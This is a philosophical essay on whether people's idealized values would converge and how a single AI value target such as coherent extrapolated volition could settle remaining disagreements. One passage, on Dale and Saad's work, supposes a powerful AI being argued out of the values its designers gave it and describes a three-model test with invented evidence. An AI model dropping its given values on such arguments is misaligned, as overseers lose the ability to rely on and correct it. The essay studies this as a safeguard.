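People can agree about nearly everything and still be almost certain to disagree about something. An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a set of idealized values has to answer twenty questions, such as how much a brother counts against a stranger and whether it would be good to live for ever. Any two people have a probability of 0.9 of agreeing on each question, and their agreeing on one question makes it neither more nor less likely that they agree on another. The probability that they agree on all twenty is

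> 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about 12 percent.

On average, such a pair would agree on eighteen of the twenty questions, so an outsider might find the two people almost indistinguishable. But 88 out of 100 such pairs would disagree about at least one question.

Real answers are probably correlated, which makes agreement on all twenty questions more likely. Someone's view about animal suffering will tend to go with their views about farming, medical experiments and wildlife. If the questions fell into four groups of five, and two people always agreed or disagreed about a whole group together, the probability that they agreed on everything would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If a single outlook settled all twenty answers, it would be 90 percent. If the questions were independent but the probability of agreement on each was 0.99, it would be about 82 percent.

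The illustration shows that the human divergence claim is compatible with widespread agreement of the kind Hopster describes, as long as the few remaining disagreements are important. It isn't evidence for the claim, because nobody knows the right numbers, or even how to count the questions when anyone can divide a question about family into ten smaller ones.

### How a common origin can divide people

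Some values that people share set them against each other, such as the tendency to put one's *own* children first, which natural selection favoured. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly observes that many people want pleasure, status and flourishing for themselves, and then for their families and communities. Two complete egoists, Bob and Sally, have the same value in one sense, but each wants things only for themselves.

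Suppose Anna's brother and another woman's brother are competing for the same scholarship. Both sisters accept that everyone has reason to help their own brother. This judgment follows from both their standpoints, so it is standpoint-invariant between them, and neither thinks the other is mistaken. But they still want different people to win, so agreement about reasons is not enough to make people's aims compatible.

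Status is even harder to share than a scholarship fund. A donor could pay for a second scholarship, but two people who each want to be the most admired person in town can't both succeed. Correcting their factual beliefs would only make this clearer to them.

Desires for comfort and status might fade on reflection, or people might eventually have as much of each as they wanted and use their remaining resources for impartial purposes. Carlsmith mentions both possibilities but regards them as convenient assumptions that still need evidence. The second is more plausible for comfort than for status, because a rival's success can always make someone want more status. Reflection might well weaken the desire for status in people who are already ashamed of it, but not everyone is.

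Natural selection doesn't always make the members of a species alike. Aubé Beaudoin describes *Paracerceis sculpta*, a small crustacean with three kinds of male. The largest guard a harem inside a sponge, the smallest sneak in, and the rest get past the guard by imitating females. The biologist David Sloan Wilson has argued that introverts and extroverts coexist among humans for a similar reason. If people's basic values also come in several forms, Albert can't assume that his neighbour shares his. In 2016, a research team linked variants of one gene to differences in people's judgments about moral dilemmas, but findings that link single genes to psychological traits have often failed to replicate. Aubé Beaudoin says that nobody has yet established how common such differences are.

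People can also share a value but hold it with different strengths. Aubé Beaudoin compares this to the fear of spiders, which ranges from slight discomfort to a phobia. According to proportionalism, a reason's weight depends on the strength of the value or desire behind it, so two people who both care about strangers could have reasons of very different weights to help them. Differences in strength are probably the most common kind of difference between ordinary people, and they are the hardest for idealization to remove. Anna could know everything about malaria and hold perfectly consistent views, and still care a little less than Ben does about people she will never meet.

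### Values pursued without limit

In everyday life, small differences in how people weigh their values often have little effect on what they do. Anna and Ben, for example, would both jump into the river to save the child. Carlsmith asks what would happen if people had far more power to put their values into effect.

Carlsmith's essay starts from Yudkowsky's worry that if a very powerful AI pursued values that were only slightly wrong, the future could be worth almost nothing. The standard example of a system with alien values is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a system whose values leave out human boredom, so that it finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. Carlsmith wonders why the worry should apply only to machines. Some of his friends would be quite happy with a future of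 endlessly repeated bliss. If they would still want that after reflection, their idealized values are, by Yudkowsky's standard, disastrously different from Yudkowsky's.

The worry rests on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Two ways of scoring possible futures might give similar scores to all the familiar ones. But if someone searches an enormous range of unfamiliar futures for the one that scores highest on the first scale, the winner may score well because of some feature that matters only on that scale, and it may be no better than a random future on the second.

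Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, a passenger can take any line because they all go the same way. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Alexander thinks moral systems agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor because people designed them to fit such cases. The systems lead to very different answers about cases nobody had in mind.

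Carlsmith's best example is classical and negative utilitarians, who often think in the same style and even read the same blogs. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, but negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. As long as their power is limited, they can easily work together on pain relief. With unlimited power, however, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarians would prefer it to be empty.

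Small differences don't always have such large effects. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding how someone should spend ten thousand dollars. Anna gives every dollar for her brother 51 points and every dollar for nets 49, and Ben does the reverse.

- If each dollar counts as much as the last, Anna would spend all the money on her brother and Ben would spend it all on nets. Their choices are completely opposed, yet Anna would give Ben's choice 490,000 points and her own 510,000, so she would think his only about 4 percent worse.
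- If each extra dollar on the same side matters less than the one before, they may choose almost the same thing. When value grows with the logarithm of the money, Anna would give her brother 5,100 dollars and Ben would give him 4,900.
- If Anna thinks that the spending is worthless unless both sides get something, while Ben counts every dollar equally, Ben would still spend everything on nets. By Anna's standards, his choice would then be worth nothing.

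A small difference in how people weigh their values is therefore not enough to cause disaster. The worst result comes when one person treats as optional something that another considers essential, as in Yudkowsky's example of boredom. It is harder to tell whether people's idealized values differ in this way than whether they differ at all, but the two kinds of utilitarian suggest that some do.

Carlsmith also points out that if every difference in values mattered, Anna could trust nobody else with great power, because no one else has exactly her values. She couldn't trust herself next month either, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and its implausibility is a good reason to doubt that values have to match exactly. He thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. He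 also says the argument from Goodhart's law needs a much better account of when the two scales diverge.

His main, more modest conclusion is that human convergence on similar values after reflection, which some people expect, is "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". That seems right, although it doesn't follow that people would diverge, which is also an empirical hypothesis. The evidence better supports expecting idealized human values to overlap widely on basic needs and familiar cases but differ over partiality, the weights of shared values and some ideals of a good life. These differences are enough for the human divergence claim, because they affect whom people help and what kind of future they would choose, but they give no reason to expect many human Caligulas.

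### Leaving room for other people's values

Many people also value letting others live by values they don't share. In the next essay in his series, Carlsmith argues that this is an important part of human ethics. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one peculiarity is that they love making paperclips, which they store in garages and warehouses. Their neighbours may think this a sad waste of money, but most would agree that it is none of their business, just as they already tolerate stamp collecting and noise music.

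Anna and Ben might therefore disagree about what is worth doing and still agree about what each may do with their own money. Carlsmith calls preferences about what others do within their own sphere "meddling preferences", and liberal societies have long experience of restraining them. Ordinary respect for other people also involves more than leaving them alone. Carlsmith thinks that a decent person gives other people's wishes some weight for their own sake and will help them on their own terms when they can easily do so. Ben might drive Anna's brother to college even though he wishes she had bought nets.

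If values like these survive idealization, people's other differences in values will cause less conflict than the comparison with paperclip maximizers suggests. But not everyone has them. A committed utilitarian may regard a garage full of paperclips as a missed chance to relieve suffering, and many religious people believe that their neighbours' private conduct matters a great deal. Carlsmith does not claim that most agents would come to respect such boundaries. People who respect them also disagree about where they lie, such as how far parents may control their children's lives or how much the state may tax the rich to help the poor.

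Tolerance works best when people can act separately. Ben can let Anna spend her ten thousand dollars as she chooses while he spends his. If an aunt left them a single sum on condition that they agree how to use it, respecting each other's values would make the conversation more pleasant, but they would still have to decide how much to give to the brother and how much to spend on the nets.

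## What a single AI value target has to choose

Suppose the aunt leaves the decision to an AI system and tells it to spend the money as Anna and Ben would both want after proper reflection. If they would still want different things, the system's designers have to decide what it should do. Designers face this problem whenever they give an AI system a single value target, the set of values it should act on, that is meant to represent many people.

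The problem hardly arises for some systems. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, allow that there may be nothing wrong with giving a personal assistant its user's preferences, provided it can significantly affect only that user. But they think a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for such systems.

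### What CEV would extrapolate

Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would not really help him.

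To extrapolate people's volition is to predict what they would want if they changed in certain ways. Yudkowsky lists four changes:

- **They knew more.** Fred would know which box to ask for.
- **They thought faster.** This includes thinking longer and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. The AI would not count his wish to kill Steve.
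- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI would predict how people would develop in each other's company.

People's wishes also govern the process itself. If Fred would not want one of his desires to influence the result, the AI should leave that desire out. If people would want a different process, the AI should switch to it.

Yudkowsky names two ways the prediction can go wrong. There is *spread* when the AI can't tell what someone would want, as when there is a 30 percent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. There is *muddle* when someone's wishes conflict, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Clara's views about the surgeon are an example of spread, since they depend on which case she considers first. The customer who thinks she ought to have the soup, and also thinks she ought to have the salad instead, is an example of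 muddle. A third quantity, *distance*, measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were.

The AI then looks for coherence between people. A wish is coherent to the extent that many people would strongly agree on it, without much spread or muddle, and few would strongly oppose it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI also needs more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

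If there is too little agreement, the AI leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts itself down safely. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in this sense. He would let the programmers try a few reasonable variations, such as extrapolating further, but not keep trying versions until one happens to produce agreement.

Within days of writing all this, Yudkowsky came to think of CEV as only a first procedure, which would ask people what procedure they wanted instead. He also demoted the rules about coherence to possible features of a later world, because if people had to compromise on how to remove a requirement to compromise, they might never escape it. But to ask humanity which rule it prefers, the AI already needs some rule for interpreting the answer. Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He writes that the decision to "hand decisions to humanity is still a decision",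 and that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results. This doesn't trouble him much as long as the result is a good place to live.

### Growing up together

Extrapolating people together makes agreement more likely, but it may do so by changing what they value. Yudkowsky favors extrapolating them together partly because people live with others, and a prediction that ignored this would describe someone who had made every decision in isolation. He also hopes to capture the social influences that make people kinder.

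Suppose the AI predicts what Anna would want after fifty years as Ben's neighbour. Ben might correct her belief that aid money disappears and point out that she admires the stranger who paid for her mother's surgery. By Street's standard, Anna would then be learning what her own values already implied. But living near Ben could also change her values without correcting any mistake, just as marriage can change someone's taste in food. If that is why she comes to care more about strangers, the AI would be acting on values that the actual Anna doesn't hold and that nothing in her present standpoint requires.

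One way to tell these changes apart would be to predict how Anna would develop in different company, perhaps with Ben, with cousins who all put family first, and in a convent. Conclusions she would reach in all of them are more likely to follow from her own values, and those that vary probably depend partly on the company. CEV would extrapolate her along with the rest of humanity. If different possible histories led her to different views, the AI would count this as spread and be cautious. But if nearly every history moved her towards the majority's view, the AI would treat that view as firmly hers.

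An Amish farmer values living apart from most of society. If he grew up farther together with eight billion other people, he might well lose that value, and he would probably not want the AI to extrapolate him this way. Yudkowsky's condition that people should approve of how the AI extrapolates them might protect him. But if everyone with a distinctive way of life relied on this condition, growing up together would produce much less agreement.

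A commenter in *CEV*, a forum discussion of the proposal, complains that this clause only hides how hard it is to reconcile people, since coherence gets harder the more the AI extrapolates. The commenter suggests finding humanity's shared wishes first and extrapolating them afterwards. That might make agreement easier, but the agreement could rest on mistakes. Anna and Ben might agree today on a charity they would both reject if they knew how it spent the money.

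Knowledge can also give people new interests. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, could end up empty. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could say how to program one, and different possible Freds would write different programs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would even recognize them.

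Yudkowsky would have the AI give less weight to a result the more distant it is from the person, meaning the harder it would be to explain to them. But distance does not separate what people's values imply from what others have added to them. A surprising consequence of a person's values might take years to explain, while a taste they would pick up from their neighbours might be easy to explain and to predict. Extrapolating people as if they had grown up together therefore probably idealizes their values in some ways and replaces them in others, so the designers need a view about which influences to include. Yudkowsky says that the extrapolated people might exclude some, such as whatever leads to the most appealing trash television, but their opinion would depend on which influences had already shaped them.

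### Why someone has to choose

CEV is one proposal among many, and a better one might avoid these problems. There is a more general argument that any single value target will favour some people:

1. People's idealized values differ on matters that the target must settle.
2. No rule for settling these matters follows from every person's standpoint.
3. Therefore, whoever adopts a rule favours some people's values over others'.

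Idealized human values may differ partly because of how people weigh their own families against strangers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that much of today's agreement may be temporary. People with very different values all want health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, they will turn to their ultimate goals, which differ.

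Forethought argues that, if there is no independent moral truth, people's shared preferences are too weak to settle the details. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. But they may not need to agree so exactly, since each might be quite content with the other's second-best future.

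The disagreement could also be about matters the target doesn't have to settle. Yudkowsky suggests that people might want only "emergency first aid" from the system and prefer to make other decisions themselves. But a very powerful system that stays out of a dispute still affects it, by leaving the result to whoever already has the advantage.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining human values through biology instead of extrapolation, because nobody can be sure CEV would produce a unique answer. But the essay describes people's evolved moral intuitions as only a partial ranking of outcomes. These intuitions clearly rule out letting AI kill everyone, yet they are compatible with many different complete sets of values. An AI built on them would therefore still need a way to fill the gaps. Choosing evolution as the standard would also need a defence, since evolution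 may explain why a person cares so much about her brother without determining how much she should care.

Caligula would accept a rule for combining people's values only if it helped him, so no rule follows from every *possible* standpoint. A target for humanity only needs a rule that all actual people would accept after idealization. Yudkowsky argues for part of such a rule by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and are afraid of making a terrible mistake. They ask what they would want an atheist American Jew to do in their place. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't. They could tell him to distrust his current opinions and extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and they can then see that they should take their own advice.

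Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate everyone's values gives people with opposed values a reason to include one another. But it works only for those who worry about being wrong and would follow the advice they would give an enemy. Yudkowsky sets aside a character called Dennis, who simply thinks he ought to own the world. The al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment also agree partly because they expect everyone to embrace Islam after enough extrapolation. Yudkowsky says he would not want them to discover that everyone would end up an atheist, because they might then interfere.

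A rule that includes everyone must also specify how far to extrapolate people, how to combine the results, and who counts as everyone. Yudkowsky would begin with all the human beings now alive and let them decide whether to add chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's advocate could reasonably object that chimpanzees have no part in that decision. Nobody has yet produced a complete rule that every idealized human being would accept, though it is hard to prove that none exists.

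In this argument, a rule favours someone's values if it satisfies them better than another available rule would have. That need not be unfair, since even a fair coin toss favours the winner. A realist can add that one rule may be correct, whoever it favours. On Street's view, the designers have only their own values and the facts to guide them, but they can still have excellent reasons to prefer some rules to others. For example, very few people's values would support a rule that handed the world to Dennis.

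### Three people and three options

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the rule. Three people, A, B and C, must choose one of three options for the group. Each person scores each option by how well it satisfies their idealized values, so more facts or reflection would not change the scores.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 6 |
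| Total | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 4 | 6 |

P wins a majority vote, because A and B both like it best. Q has the highest total score, and R has the highest minimum score. Each rule has some merit. If we move from P to Q, A and B lose only one point each and C gains four, but a majority vote doesn't take the size of gains and losses into account. If we then move to R, C gains another two points and A and B lose three each, which someone who cares most about the worst-off person will think worthwhile.

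The result also depends on how C's scores are scaled relative to the others'. If we multiply C's scores by 4, they become 0, 16 and 24. The totals are then 20, 34 and 36, so the rule that maximizes the total picks R instead of Q. The lowest scores are 0, 9 and 6, so the rule that maximizes the worst-off person's score picks Q instead of R. The majority vote does not change.

We can't determine from C's preferences which set of numbers to use. With either set, C would be equally happy with Q for certain or with a lottery with a two-thirds chance of R and a one-third chance of P, since 4 is two thirds of 6 and 16 is two thirds of 24. We could know everything C would choose, even between lotteries, without knowing whether C's 6 means as much as A's 6.

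We need a further assumption to compare the scales. One convention gives each person's favourite option a score of 1 and their least favourite a score of 0. Q then wins with about 2.17 points to P's 2. But this convention treats someone who hardly cares about the decision as if they had as much at stake as someone whose life depends on it.

CEV also requires this kind of comparison because it takes account of how strongly people hold their wishes. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a wish counts for more if strong emotions or a settled philosophy support it, and opposition counts for less if it is muddled. A fanatic with a clear goal could therefore have more influence than a thoughtful person with doubts. Extrapolation might remove the fanaticism, but it might also leave the thoughtful person with just as many doubts.

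### Acting only on what people agree about

A cautious designer might have the AI act only where A, B and C all agree, instead of choosing between them. C ranks the options in the opposite order to A and B, so the three never agree on which of two options is better. They can agree only on how an option compares with the AI doing nothing.

Suppose doing nothing would be worth 1 point to each of them. They would all prefer either Q or R to doing nothing, but C would prefer doing nothing to P. The overlap excludes P without deciding between Q and R. If doing nothing were worth 5 points to C, only R would be acceptable to everyone. The designer has avoided ranking the options, but the result depends heavily on the default. In practice the default is usually the present state of affairs, which suits some people much better than others. Waiting can also be dangerous, as Dale and Saad point out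 about combat and highway driving.

If every person has a veto, one person could block a cure for malaria, so the designer also has to decide how much opposition is enough to block a change. There is still a good case for starting with what people's values have in common. Forethought imagines people with different values each listing the improvements they want, with curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty near the top of every list. An AI that started with those could do a great deal of good before the lists diverged, as long as it didn't close off what people wanted later.

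Kazeev and Phan (*Position*, June 2026) look for common ground in what people need for almost any purpose. They propose that AI systems aim at competence, within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to different people's values only where those constraints allow. They argue in part that many people currently want things an AI should not support, citing an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. That counts against copying people's present attitudes, but it is weaker evidence about idealized values, since many of those adults might change their minds if they knew how such punishment affects children.

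Kazeev and Phan object that CEV still makes everything depend on what people would want, whereas nearly everyone needs accurate information and competent help whatever they want. Even Caligula needs these, but people who need the same means can still have different ends. An honest and competent system could carry out P, Q or R equally well. Kazeev and Phan accept that the user's goal determines what counts as success, and they leave legitimate disagreements about goals to methods that represent a range of views.

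Kazeev and Phan's constraints also override some idealized values. Suppose a patient would want her doctor to exaggerate a treatment's chances, because false hope would help her keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid an AI to tell her this lie, even if all of idealized humanity approved of it. There are good reasons for this rule, since a system that may deceive people for their own good is hard to supervise, but it puts honesty above what the patient would want. Kazeev and Phan admit that their commitment to external standards belongs to a particular tradition, but reply that accuracy, for example, depends on how the world is and not on what a population prefers.

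### Bargaining

People who want different things often do better by trading than by voting. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return. Similarly, Ben could offer to tutor Anna's brother for free if she agreed to spend more of the aunt's money on nets.

Forethought thinks that trade could achieve a great deal in a much richer future. People with ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to utilitarians, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members had both. Trade helps less when each side values every extra galaxy as much as the last and has its own exact idea of how to use it. It can be especially hard when the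 two sides' values differ only slightly. For example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict or choose a fair bargain. For each option, one takes each person's gain over what they would get without a deal, and multiplies the gains together. The option with the highest product wins. If A, B and C would all get 0 without a deal, the results are:

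> P: 10 × 10 × 0 = 0
>
> Q: 9 × 9 × 4 = 324
>
> R: 6 × 6 × 6 = 216

So they choose Q. Multiplying C's scores by 4 would multiply every product by 4 and leave the order unchanged, which means nobody has to compare C's scale with A's. This is an advantage over adding the scores.

But the method's result depends heavily on what each person would get without a deal. If C could get 3 points alone while A and B still got nothing, Q would score 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 and R would score 6 × 6 × 3 = 108, so R would win. If A and B could impose P, they would have no reason to bargain. The three people's idealized values are the same in each case, and only their power has changed.

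Forethought likewise says that the outcome of bargaining depends on who has power, when the bargaining happens and what follows if it fails. People with modest wants might be easy to satisfy today, but once they were rich they might want more and more galaxies. Bargainers could also use threats. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat a great many unless Bob, who does care about them, gave her what she wanted. Bob might pay, and the money would go to something he thought worthless.

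Caligula would have a strong bargaining position. Without a deal he would torture his prisoners and enjoy it, so everyone else would have to make concessions to prevent it. Most people would say he has no right to use torture as his fallback. But to exclude it, the designers have to decide what people may do before the bargaining begins, and their answer will depend on values that Caligula doesn't share.

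### A moral parliament

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament in 2021 as a way for one person to decide under moral uncertainty. The person imagines delegates for several moral theories, gives more seats to the theories that seem more plausible to them, and does what the delegates would agree on. A designer could use a similar parliament in which the delegates represent the values of different people.

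In the example, P wins two to one if each person gets one seat, but the vote is tied if each outlook gets one, because A and B have the same outlook. Both arrangements seem reasonable, depending on whether one wants to represent people or outlooks. Allowing the delegates to trade votes might produce Q, but the outcome would then also depend on everything that affects bargaining.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament for a different purpose, made up of AI systems that think in different ways and do not represent anybody. Dale and Saad worry that an evolutionary argument like Street's could persuade a powerful AI to abandon the values its designers gave it. For example, an AI that had learned to distrust people's bias towards their own species might also dismiss their concern for friends and family. It could then ignore Anna's feelings for her brother on the grounds that natural selection produced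 them.

Different AI systems would probably fall for different arguments, so if the parliament can act only when most or all of its members agree, a bad argument should usually lead to inaction, which people can correct later. Dale and Saad sketch a test with three copies of GPT-4. One would reason as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences, and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would give them invented evidence that people believe premature death is bad only because of evolution, then ask them to vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The three wouldn't know that the person was imaginary. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

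This looks like a sensible precaution against a sudden change in an AI's values, but it was not designed to settle disagreements between people. Dale and Saad leave open how many members to have, what they may vote on, how much agreement they need and whether they may make deals. If the members represented A, B and C, a two-thirds majority would choose P, and requiring unanimity would bring back the problem of the default.

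### Separate domains

If A, B and C don't need to share one option, A and B can have P while C has R. Each then gets their highest score, and nobody has to compare scales or count seats. This is the most attractive solution whenever it is available, and people already rely on it when they furnish their homes or choose a religion.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, applies a similar idea to AI systems. It proposes that these systems help people flourish without imposing one ideal of a good life, and that users and communities decide what to aim for. One person might want a system that simply follows instructions, while Alex might ask for one that reminds him of his plans for his seventies whenever he reaches for a cigarette. People would then do much of the work of idealizing their own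 values. This helps less when what one user wants affects another. In those cases, Laukkonen and colleagues favour many legitimate centres of oversight over a single authority.

Someone still has to decide how large each domain is and what its owner may do there. Yudkowsky considers a rule that lets people do anything they like with their own computers, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. Caligula would accept a galaxy of his own on those terms. But most other people care what happens to his victims wherever they are, so they wouldn't regard what he does there as his concern alone.

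Children are another difficulty. Yudkowsky points out that it is parents, not babies, who want babies to become ordinary adults. An AI that gave every baby its own domain and extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn the baby into something no parent would recognize. He thinks it is safer to start with a shared decision, because humanity could later choose separate domains, but people who already had separate domains would have no way to change the rules between them.

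A libertarian might answer that a shared decision can be just as hard to undo. Yudkowsky says that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent from all later decisions. He takes this possibility seriously but refuses to rule it out with a bill of rights, because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. So he accepts a risk to minorities to avoid making the programmers' mistakes permanent. Someone who expected to be in the minority could reasonably prefer the bill of rights.

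### Agreeing on a procedure

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that designers should stop looking for a single set of values. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same ethics, and they cite CEV as an example of it. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They likewise try to develop an approach to AI safety that doesn't assume convergence.

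They point out that courts, legislatures and traffic laws let people live together without agreeing on what matters. A person can accept a judge's ruling because the process was legitimate or because the police will enforce it. They propose that AI systems should similarly fit the norms of the setting they work in. Communities would adapt the systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them.

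Leibo and colleagues support this with evidence that disagreements persist even among educated people with plenty of time to think. That is only weak evidence about idealized values, but their proposal requires only that nobody can count on convergence. They are a little unfair to CEV, which Yudkowsky designed to stop safely if people's wishes turn out not to cohere. If it stopped, though, people would need another way to decide, and the institutions that Leibo and colleagues describe are an obvious candidate.

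Those institutions have to make substantive choices too. One of the paper's examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Suppose the baker's church and the couple's friends each have an AI that follows their own norms. The two systems may explain the dispute very well, but a court or legislature will have to settle it, and different courts would reach different decisions. Some members of the church may also have been willing to make the cake. If the church's leaders decide how its AI behaves, those members' values will count for less than if each member had a vote.

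Yudkowsky's case for CEV is also a case for using a procedure to set an AI's values. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he insists that programmers should not build an AI around ideas they like, such as libertarianism or socialism. A procedure that takes everyone's values into account gives programmers fewer opportunities to favour themselves than a list of values they wrote. They still have to make some choice, but they can make it with more or less regard for other people.

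He also suggests limits on the programmers' influence. They might appoint a tolerant and broad-minded person as a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If a version of the procedure failed, they could try another, up to three in all. He calculates that choosing among three versions gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is the influence of a single yes-or-no choice. But this figure depends only on the number of versions, not on how much their outcomes differ. If the three versions led to P, Q and R, the programmers' choice among them would decide everything that A, B and C disagreed about.

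A procedure that people can revise also lets them correct mistakes in it, including mistakes about how to idealize anyone's values. To stay revisable, it has to protect the losing side's ability to argue and vote again. That protection limits what a majority can do, so it favours people who want to keep the question open over those who think they have already answered it.

Anna and Ben disagree about their aunt's money, but they might still agree to divide it equally, toss a coin or ask a cousin to decide. Each would then have some reason to accept the result. But the cousin put three younger sisters through college, and Ben may want to know that before he agrees to let her decide, because it could influence her decision.
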